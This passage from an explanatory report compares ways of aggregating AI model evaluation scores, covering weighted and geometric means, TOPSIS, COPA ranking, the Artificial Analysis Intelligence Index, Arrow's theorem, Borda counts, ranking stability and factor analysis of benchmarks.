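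The weight people give each attribute can also change. Reflection asked annotators to rate Beam's responses on nine attributes, with new ratings every two weeks during training. Coverage of the request had the most influence on overall preference for early versions of the model, but it mattered less for later, stronger versions, while staying focused mattered more. Weights estimated from one generation of models may therefore be out of date for the next.

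### How much a good score can make up for a bad one

With an arithmetic mean, a point gained on one measure makes up for a fixed number of points lost on another, however low the second score falls. A system that refused only 5% of harmful requests but scored 1.00 on the other three measures would average 0.7625, the same as C.

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. With weights that add up to 1, it is the product of the scores after each is raised to the power of its weight. Proportional changes offset each other, so with equal weights, halving one score cancels out doubling another. The system with 5% refusals gets 0.473 and C gets 0.761. For single systems, the unweighted geometric mean gives the same order as hypervolume with a reference point of zero. The order doesn't depend on whether a measure is in cents or dollars, but it does depend on where the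 measure's zero is. After min-max scaling, a system that comes last on any measure gets a total of zero, as with hypervolume.

The weighted Chebyshev score, which the R2 indicator uses for its imagined users, counts only a system's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. Improvements on other measures don't change the score, so they can't compensate for that shortfall. With equal weights and an ideal of 1 on every measure, the largest shortfall is 0.30 for C, 0.40 for each of A, B and D, and 0.95 for the lopsided system.

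TOPSIS, short for "technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution", scores each system by its distances from two hypothetical systems. It first divides each column by the square root of the sum of its squared scores, then multiplies the column by its weight. Next it builds an ideal system from the best value in each column and an "anti-ideal" one from the worst. If d⁺ is a system's straight-line distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal, its score is d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻), where 1 is best.

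| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Largest shortfall (low is good) | TOPSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.40 | 0.555 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.40 | 0.506 |
| C | 0.763 | 0.761 | 0.30 | 0.584 |
| D | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.40 | 0.473 |
| E | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.45 | 0.283 |

TOPSIS ranks A above B, the reverse of min-max scaling. Its scaling doesn't stretch truthfulness scores the way min-max does, and squaring the distances gives extra influence to large gaps, such as A's lead over the lowest score for harmless requests. The ideal and anti-ideal come from the systems in the table, so adding a system can again reverse the order of two others.

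*Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) combines capability and safety scores using distance from the optimal score, with the stated aim of rewarding balance. Two models that score (0.80, 0.80) and (1.00, 0.60) have the same average, but their straight-line distances from (1, 1) are 0.28 and 0.40, so the first ranks higher. A high score on one measure can still partly offset a low score on the other. Where no offset is acceptable, a fixed limit is more direct.

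### Systems that no weighted average can choose

Some systems on the Pareto front can never come first on a weighted average, whatever the weights. Take only task success and refusals, and replace C with a system C′ at (0.78, 0.70). A is at (0.90, 0.60) and B at (0.70, 0.90), so C′ is better than A at refusing and better than B at tasks, and neither dominates it. If task success has weight w and refusals have 1 − w, the averages are

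A: 0.60 + 0.30w, B: 0.90 − 0.20w, C′: 0.70 + 0.08w.

C′ beats A only if 0.10 > 0.22w, so w must be below about 0.45. It beats B only if 0.28w > 0.20, so w must be above about 0.71. No weight satisfies both conditions.

Under any weights, at least one of A and B beats C′, because C′ lies below the straight line between them. Sending 40% of requests to A and 60% to B would give (0.78, 0.78) on average, which dominates C′. The mixture's weighted average always lies between A's and B's, so the higher of those two must also beat C′. But a buyer who can use only one system cannot have the mixture, and C′ might suit that buyer best.

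A weighted Chebyshev score, which favours the system whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest, can choose C′. With 60% of the weight on task success and an ideal of (1, 1), the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.132 for C′, 0.160 for A and 0.180 for B. Allmendinger and colleagues note that non-linear methods are more useful than weighted sums when a front bends inwards. But being non-linear isn't enough, because no weighted geometric mean puts C′ first either.

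### COPA: ranks in place of scores

Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) address scaling and weighting together in *COPA*. They argue that two measures can be incomparable even when both run from 0 to 1, because the same value may be ordinary on one and exceptional on the other. They therefore express every score as a position in the population of models, so that 0.10 means "in the top 10%" on any measure.

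Statisticians call such a position a cumulative probability. The true distribution of models is unknown, so Javaloy and colleagues estimate the position from ranks. For model i on measure k, with n models in the table,

uᵢₖ = (number of models better than i on measure k) / n.

They then choose the model with the smallest value of

[(w₁uᵢ₁)^p + (w₂uᵢ₂)^p + … + (wₘuᵢₘ)^p]^(1/p),

where the weights w add up to 1 and p is at least 1. With p = 1 this is a weighted average of ranks, which makes it a relative of the Borda count used in voting. As p grows, the worst positions count for more, and at p = ∞ the formula becomes a weighted Chebyshev score. The weights have a fairly simple meaning. If one measure has 0.75 and another 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first is worth as much as being in the top 75% on the second.

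With equal weights on measures 1 to 4, p = 1 gives the same tie between B and C as average rank. At p = ∞, C wins because its worst position is 0.40, compared with 0.60 for B and 0.80 for each of the others.

With two measures, setting p = 1 can fail to single out any model between the ends of a front. Among models on a front without ties, the best on one measure is the worst on the other, the second best is the second worst, and so on. If the table contains only those models, the two ranks add up to the same total for each of them. Equal weights then produce a complete tie, and unequal weights always put a model at one end of the front first. Javaloy and colleagues found nearly this result on an artificial front, where p = 1 almost always led to the extremes. Higher values of p spread the selected models more evenly, but with many measures the weights at p = ∞ become hard to tune.

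Their main demonstration compared 2,148 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks and on the carbon dioxide (CO₂) emitted in running them. Of these, 487 were on the front. The next table shows what four methods selected when performance and emissions had equal weight. Simple additive weighting (SAW) divides each measure by its maximum before adding, and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives priorities from pairwise comparisons.

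| Method | Base of the chosen model | Average score | Position on score | CO₂ | Position on CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.5 | top 0.9% | 3.53 kg | top 87% |
| SAW | GPT-2 | 6.0 | top 91% | 0.04 kg | top 0.05% |
| AHP | Falcon3-7B | 34.9 | top 7% | 0.62 kg | top 21% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | top 17% | 0.60 kg | top 18% |

The plain sum and SAW each chose a model almost entirely on one measure. AHP's choice was balanced, as Javaloy and colleagues accept, but they object that AHP reached only a few models on the front as the weights changed. COPA's choice ranks almost equally on both measures. Yet it performs 5.6 points worse than AHP's choice and emits only about 0.02 kg, or 3%, less CO₂. Many users would consider that a bad trade-off. Ranks make the difference in emissions look larger because many models have emissions in that small interval.

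COPA's weights also need care when p = ∞, because the formula then uses only the largest weighted term. In a second analysis with all seven measures, Javaloy and colleagues gave CO₂ a weight α and divided the rest equally among the six benchmarks. At α = 1/2, each benchmark has a weight of 1/12, but the six weights don't combine to balance CO₂'s. Being in the top 10% on CO₂ counts the same as being in the top 60% on the worst benchmark.

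Other experiments tested whether scaling had distorted published comparisons. One involved 14 methods for training a model on five image tasks. Researchers in that field often average each method's relative difference from a baseline. On one task the baseline's error was almost zero, which made small differences look huge, and the average ranked the 14 methods exactly as that task alone did. The method that COPA ranked last at every tested p came third, and the one COPA ranked first came sixth. (The original study had noticed the problem and reported that task separately.)

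The distortion can occur even when every measure is an accuracy. In a comparison of methods on four unfamiliar types of image, accuracies varied much more on some types than on others, so the plain average mostly reflected the types with the widest spread. The plain average ranked Mixup below HGP, while min-max scaling and every version of COPA ranked Mixup above HGP. In a third comparison, of 15 automated machine-learning tools on 104 measures, using ranks removed the need to choose a reference model or leave outliers off the chart.

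These experiments show that scaling changes conclusions, but they don't show that COPA's conclusions are right, because there is no independent record of which model users would have been happiest with. Javaloy and colleagues also warn that COPA, like other rank-based methods, may miss an abrupt change in quality, so users should always check the original scores. For example, if 100 systems refused between 99.0% and 99.9% of harmful requests and another refused only 50%, ranks would spread the 100 over almost the whole scale and put the last system just one step below them.

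The estimate also treats the models as independent draws from a population. Under that assumption, the standard error of a middle position is 0.5/√n, or about 0.01 for 2,148 models and 0.22 for five. Leaderboards often contain many variants of one model, which violates the assumption. A developer who uploads more variants also changes the other models' positions.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

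Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known composite scores for language models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the score, from November 2026, as a weighted average of nine evaluations. The next table compares the weights in this version with those in version 4.3, from September.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
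|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 10% |
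| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | – | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 10% | 10% (a selection) |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 10% | 10% (new version, hard subset) |

Most components are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number based on wins and losses against other models. The index converts it with (Elo − 500)/2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The component's official weight is 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to the component score and 0.75 points to the 100-point index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points with no change in the official weight.

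Some components limit how much good performance can offset failures. For example, a task in AutomationBench-AA scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail, however much of the work it completes. But AutomationBench-AA counts for only 5% of the total, so a model can make up for such failures on other evaluations. None of the nine evaluations tests refusal of harmful requests. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a separate Safety Index that measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

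The index had nine versions between January and November 2026, and each major revision changed the scale. Claude Fable 5, with another model as a fallback, scored 60 on version 4.1 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 50 on version 4.3 in September. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 51 on version 4.3. The new versions contained harder tests, so the lower scores don't mean that the models had got worse. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on a later model page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, probably because the version had changed again. A chart that joined scores from different versions into one line would show changes in performance that didn't happen.

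Gaps between models can also change. OODA Loop's launch report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, described Astra as performing similarly to the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. On version 4.3, Astra was six points ahead. Terminal-Bench 4.0, new in that version, accounts for 1.9 of those points, because it has 10% of the weight and Astra led on it by 19.2 percentage points.

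### Whose weights?

Artificial Analysis defends the use of a single number. It concedes that its index has limitations and may not apply to every use, but is confident that no other existing metric is as useful for comparing language models overall. People who must compare dozens of models cannot study every test, and they can at least criticise a published formula. Javaloy and colleagues add that anyone who chooses a model has in effect ranked the candidates, whether or not they say how. A developer also needs a target, and Reflection used its overall score both to compare versions of Beam and to guide improvements.

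The right weights arguably depend on the user. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 with a composite score of 26.0 on version 5.0, and scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. An office that wants reports written would value this model very differently from a laboratory that wants experiments analysed, and the composite score reflects neither one's priorities. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that leaderboard averages may be too simplistic.

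Artificial Analysis now partly accepts this reply. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. The company also keeps price out of the Intelligence Index and plots it separately. On version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, but Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Publishing the component scores with a default set of weights would serve both sides, since readers in a hurry could use the total and others could recalculate it with their own weights.

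Weighting each measure by how often its task comes up suits everyday work better than safety. Only one request in a million may ask for help with a weapon, so refusals would get almost no weight, yet one wrong answer could do more harm than thousands of badly written reports.

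## Can rankings be combined without a common scale?

Evaluators can avoid choosing a common scale by combining rankings instead of scores. This is like counting votes in an election, with the measures as voters and the systems as candidates. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has dealt with such counts since the eighteenth century. It shows that every method of combining rankings has some defect.

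### Majorities that run in a circle

The "favour" relation uses majority comparison, in which the system that is better on more measures wins. On measures 1 to 3, this rule produces a cycle among A, B and D.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | A (0.90) | B (0.70) | D (0.60) |
| Refusal of harmful requests | B (0.90) | D (0.70) | A (0.60) |
| Answering of harmless requests | D (0.90) | A (0.80) | B (0.60) |

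System A beats system B, B beats D, and D beats A, each by two measures to one, so no ranking of the three systems agrees with all these results. This can happen even though each measure is consistent on its own, because a different pair of measures forms the majority in each comparison. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Cycles also occur in real results. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* is an open-source framework that tests models for accuracy and other qualities, such as efficiency and bias. One of its leaderboards uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) analysed each subject separately, treating HELM's measures as voters. In Formal Logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models (0.65), followed by Qwen1.5 (0.49) and GPT-3.5 (0.40). Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed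 by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. By two measures to one, GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

### Borda count and mean win rate

The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each system a single score. On every measure, a system gets one point for each system it beats and half a point for each tie, and systems are ranked by their total points. A system's mean win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, counting ties as half wins. With n systems and m measures, this equals its Borda total divided by m(n − 1). The divisor is the same for every system, so both methods give the same order, as does average rank.

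Adding a system can therefore reverse the order of two others under the Borda count and mean win rate, as it can under average rank. Across the five measures, D beats A by three points to two. When E is added, A beats it on task success and harmless requests and ties with it on truthfulness, which brings A's total to 4.5. D beats E only on harmless requests, which brings its total to 4. A now ranks above D, although neither system's results have changed.

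Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in High School World History. They took the 15 most accurate models and averaged their ranks on accuracy, time and answer length. Adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude-3-Opus lost a place on time. At least one pair of models changed order in this way in 44 of the 57 subjects.

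A Borda count can also contradict a clear majority. In an example from Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, one model beats another on six of nine tasks, yet the two tie on points in a field of three. After a fourth model joins, the loser of that direct comparison leads by 19 points to 16. (The paper gives 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

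### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining the rankings from two or more measures into an overall ranking of three or more systems can meet all five of the following conditions.

| Condition | Meaning for a table of systems | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority comparison, used only where there are no cycles |
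| Social ordering | The result ranks every pair, possibly as a tie, and contains no cycles | Majority comparison |
| Weak Pareto | If every measure puts x above y, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of x and y depends only on how each measure orders x and y | Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No single measure always decides the result | Ranking by truthfulness alone |

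Pareto dominance breaks the second condition, because it leaves incomparable systems unranked.

The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. An average of raw scores uses each system's scores directly, so the order of A and B doesn't depend on which other systems are in the table. But averaging requires a common scale, and Zhang and Hardt object that a shared scale doesn't make scores comparable. If one task is easier to improve on than another, an average rewards progress on the easier task more.

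The theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every conceivable table, but a method can still succeed on a particular one. If the rankings follow certain patterns, majority comparison meets the other four conditions. Evaluators can also report less than a full ranking, such as a shortlist.

### More varied tasks make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable the rankings of real benchmarks are. They gave each benchmark a diversity score, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as varied as random ones. They also measured sensitivity, the most they could alter the overall ranking by changing something that should be irrelevant.

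For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change was adding models. The researchers ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then added whichever of the others changed that ranking most. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers to a task with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their order.

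The rankings of more diverse benchmarks changed more. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the worst choice of noise reversed 54% of pairs and moved one model by 86% of the length of the list. On SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, it reversed 12% of pairs and moved one model by 33% of the length of the list. On more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of their list.

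These are worst cases, which Zhang and Hardt found by searching for the most disruptive change. The noise test also tests weights, because halving the gaps on a task has the same effect as halving its weight. Zhang and Hardt allowed noise in about 99% of a task, so one task could count a hundred times as much as another, and few evaluators would choose such weights. But even when they allowed noise in at most half of each task, which limits the difference in weights to a factor of two, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved by 45% of the list.

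Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions. If every task ranked the models identically, neither reweighting the tasks nor adding models could change the order of the original models. A very stable ranking may therefore mean only that the tasks are redundant.

### When majorities give a consistent ranking

Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns that prevent cycles. The first two guarantee a consistent ranking when the number of measures is odd, and the third does so for three or more measures.

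Rankings are *single-peaked* if the systems can be arranged in a line so that, on every measure, systems rank lower the further they are to either side of the top-ranked one. Ordering systems by model size might produce such a line, with the smallest model ranked first on speed and a large one ranked first on accuracy. On measures 1 to 3, A, C and B fit the line A–C–B, and the majority ranking is A, C, B. Three systems fit such a line exactly when one of them never comes last, and that system goes in the middle. A, B and D fit no such line because each comes last on one measure.

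Rankings are *group-separable* if every selection of three or more systems can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one group entirely above the other. Different measures can favour different groups. For example, two large models might both be more accurate than two small ones, while both small ones are faster.

The third pattern is near-agreement, where any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of systems. All the disagreements must then be about the same two neighbours in the ranking, so they cannot form a cycle.

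Gordienko and colleagues tested how common these patterns are by combining 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six measures. The measures were running time, answer length and four versions of accuracy. The next table shows the percentage of combinations in which each pattern held in all 57 subjects.

| Pattern | Accuracy measures only | With time or length | All combinations |
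|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 99.0% | 33.1% | 40.9% |
| Group-separable | 88.0% | 27.5% | 34.7% |
| Near-agreement | 79.3% | 4.3% | 13.2% |

Majorities can be consistent without any of these patterns. Counting each subject separately, majority comparison was transitive (free of cycles and similar contradictions) in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

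The high overall rate is largely due to the choice of measures. The four versions of accuracy differ only in how strictly the model's text must match the correct answer, so they rank the models almost identically. With three of them, majorities were always consistent. With two of them and one efficiency measure, the rate was 99.94%, but the two accuracy measures usually agree and so decide the majority, leaving efficiency with little influence. As with a dictator, the ranking is then consistent largely because it follows a single ordering. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the rate fell to 80.84%, which is a better guide to tables whose measures cover different qualities.

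The number of models matters too.

| Models | Measures | Consistent in HELM MMLU | Consistent in random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 4 | 58.5% | 0.03% |

The rows with nine models come from a single set, so they say little about other long lists.

Gordienko and colleagues also report cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, which is compatible with the 93.65% because the two figures count different things. For each subject, they tried every set of three models with every set of three measures from a different list of six, which included only one version of accuracy, and counted the subject if they found a single cycle. With 22 models, that is 1,540 × 20 = 30,800 combinations, so even if only one in a thousand were cyclic, a subject would contain about 30 cycles. The 93.65% is the share of consistent cases among mostly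 short lists, many of them with several versions of accuracy. The count of 44 subjects with reversals also comes from a search for any change, in this case among the 105 pairs of 15 models.

### From a full ranking to a shortlist

Gordienko and colleagues recommend a stepwise test:

1. Rank the systems on each measure and check for the three patterns. If one holds with a suitable number of measures, use the majority ranking.
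2. If none holds, check the majorities directly, and report their ranking if it is complete and consistent.
3. If it isn't, look for one system that beats every other.
4. If there is none, find the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Report this shortlist along with the conflicts inside it, and choose from it according to the needs of the application, such as the highest accuracy.

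They tried the test on HELM MMLU, using accuracy, time and answer length as measures. They also tried it on two collections of results for classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. PMLB has 63 datasets, with accuracy and two kinds of robustness as measures. OpenML has 80 datasets, with accuracy and two running times.

| Results | At least one pattern holds | Majorities give a full ranking | One system beats all others |
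|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 5% | 50% | 76% |

On OpenML, 19 datasets had no overall winner, and the last step produced a shorter list for 18 of them. The table also shows that the patterns miss many consistent rankings. Evaluators with a finished table could skip the first step, because checking the majorities directly would find the same rankings. The patterns still help explain why the majorities agree.

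A winner is also more robust than a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues took the HELM cases with a consistent ranking and redrew the exam questions at random. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, while the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

The test does not shorten the list of invented systems. On measures 1 to 3, A beats C, C beats B, B beats E, E beats D, and D beats A, so the smallest group contains all five, even E, which both B and C dominate. Evaluators should therefore remove dominated systems first. Here that removes E, but A, C, B and D still form a cycle. The shortlist is then the same as the Pareto front, and the buyer has to decide which measure matters most.

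### What rankings leave out

Majority comparison, like average rank, ignores the size of differences, so even a consistent ranking can be hard to defend. In the subject Human Aging, the rankings of three models are single-peaked, and the majorities give the following order.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length | Majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 s | 1.000 bytes | 1 |
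| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2% | 0.380 s | 1.013 bytes | 2 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 s | 1.027 bytes | 3 |

The most accurate model ranks last. GPT-3.5 is 9.4 percentage points less accurate but ranks higher because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are about a hundredth of a byte shorter, differences that few users would notice.

Pairwise tallies also lose information about which voters agree with one another. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which users vote on six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse order. In another, every user's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same pairwise results and the same leaderboard, with a, b and c at the top. These three include every user's favourite in the second population, but 40% of users in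 the first prefer f to all three.

The same could happen with measures. If four of ten measures were safety tests and all four ranked f first, a leaderboard based on pairwise results could still place f last. Haghtalab and colleagues propose that no more than about 1/k of voters should prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it. With k = 3, the limit is about one third, so a top three without f would fail because four of the ten measures rank f above all three.

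HELM has stopped using rankings for its headline results. According to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), HELM was originally meant to test models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Its earlier general leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, ranked models by mean win rate. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced this with the mean score because mean win rate depends on which models are compared, and tiny differences in scores can change the ranks. *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) also reports mean scores.

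Unlike rankings, the new rule is sensitive to large gaps between scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first on HELM Capabilities with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of a high score on one olympiad-level mathematics test. It was not the best model on any of the other four tests, and Claude led on two of them. The change was easy because all five tests measure capability and four already had scores from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues only had to rescale the fifth, a rating from 1 to 10. Averaging all the qualities in HELM's original plan would be harder because it would require a common scale for toxicity and time in seconds.

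## How many separate qualities do the measures capture?

A table with twenty columns may cover far fewer than twenty separate qualities. For instance, the five tests in HELM Capabilities all measure capability, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. If the scores in two columns always rise and fall together, an evaluator may want to merge the columns or drop one.

Correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 to 1 (exactly together). It is a fraction. The numerator is each system's distance from the average on one measure times its distance from the average on the other, added up over all systems. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances. For refusals of harmful requests and truthfulness, this gives 0.0225/√(0.050 × 0.022) = 0.68.

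### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns with new ones, called components, that don't correlate with one another. It usually starts by converting the scores to z-scores, which gives each column an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across systems, given that the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With two positively correlated measures, the first component weights both equally (0.71 each), and the second is the difference between the two measures.

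| System | Refusal, z-score | Truthfulness, z-score | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.50 | −0.15 | −1.17 | −0.95 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.36 | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| D | −0.50 | −1.66 | −1.53 | 0.82 |
| E | 0 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1.68 | 0.32 |

The two original columns have a total variance of 2, and so do the two components. The first component has a variance of 1.68, so its "share of variance explained" is 1.68/2 = 84%. One number per system therefore preserves most of the differences between systems on these two measures. The remaining 16% comes mostly from A, which is more truthful than its refusals would suggest, and D, which is less truthful than its refusals would suggest.

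On measures 1 to 4, the first component explains 59% of the variance. Its weights are −0.03 for task success, 0.57 for refusals, −0.58 for answering harmless requests and 0.58 for truthfulness. A system can raise its score on this component by refusing more harmless requests, so the component doesn't measure quality. E scores above A largely because E answers so few harmless requests. Random scores for five systems on four measures would give a first component of about the same size, so 59% is unremarkable. Analysts often check for this with parallel analysis, which compares their components with those from random data in a table of the same shape.

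The share also depends on which systems are in the table. If we add an old, weak system that scores 0.20 on all four measures, the correlation between task success and refusals rises from −0.37 to 0.75, because the new system is far below the others on both. The first component then explains 84% of the variance. Its weights are all positive, so it looks like general quality, even though the original five systems still have the same trade-offs.

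Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that the range of models compared strongly affects such results. One of its data series runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. A buyer choosing among this year's leading models compares a much narrower range, where the measures may disagree more.

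### Factor analysis and the general factor

PCA only summarises the scores, whereas factor analysis proposes an explanation for them. It assumes that each system has some amount of an unobserved quality, the factor, and that

standardised score = loading × factor + a remainder specific to the measure.

If one factor accounts for the correlations among the measures, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings, and analysts can check whether it does. The square of a measure's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains.

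In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor to explain this. Language models show a similar pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied PCA to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The next two emphasised reasoning and programming, and together the three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues caution that such results depend heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

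*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) fitted a single factor to each of two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 3,792 models on the first and 1,543 on the second. The loadings for the second version are based on scores corrected for guessing.

| Version 1 | Loading | Version 2 | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1.00 | BBH (varied hard tasks) | 0.97 |
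| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.96 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.96 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.93 | GPQA (graduate science) | 0.65 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.92 | IFEval (following instructions) | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.74 | MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding misconceptions) | 0.65 | MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 0.55 |

All the loadings are positive, which supports a general factor. The average of their squares implies that this factor explains about 77% of the variance on version 1 of the leaderboard but only 54% on version 2. New benchmarks and a different set of models therefore made the leaderboard look much less one-dimensional.

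A single factor also fitted the first version poorly, scoring 0.304 on a standard index of misfit where anything above 0.08 counts as poor. It predicts a correlation of about 0.6 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA (the product of their loadings, 0.93 × 0.65), but the correlation is 0.46 in Federiakin's revised model. MMLU and GSM8K correlate more strongly than the factor predicts, probably because both include mathematics. High loadings therefore do not prove that one number is enough to summarise the measures.

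Two more studies find a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. Parallel analysis supported a single factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis supported up to three, and the paper used three in its main predictions. *ADELE technical blog* attributes this kind of disagreement partly to the tests, which may cover too few of the relevant abilities to show how many there are.

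Most of these benchmarks measure capability, so they can't show that speed, cost or safety belongs to the same dimension. Gordienko and colleagues describe single-peaked rankings as a counterpart, for ranks, of scores that lie along one dimension. They found such rankings much more rarely once they included time or answer length.

### What the second component contains

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tests in which models act on a computer or in a game, and negative for tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness". Many scores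 were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability affects performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

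The reason two scores rise together matters to anyone who wants to drop one of the measures. If a single ability drives both scores, one will probably remain a good guide to the other. If they rise together only because developers work on both, they could diverge as soon as a developer neglects one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

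score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

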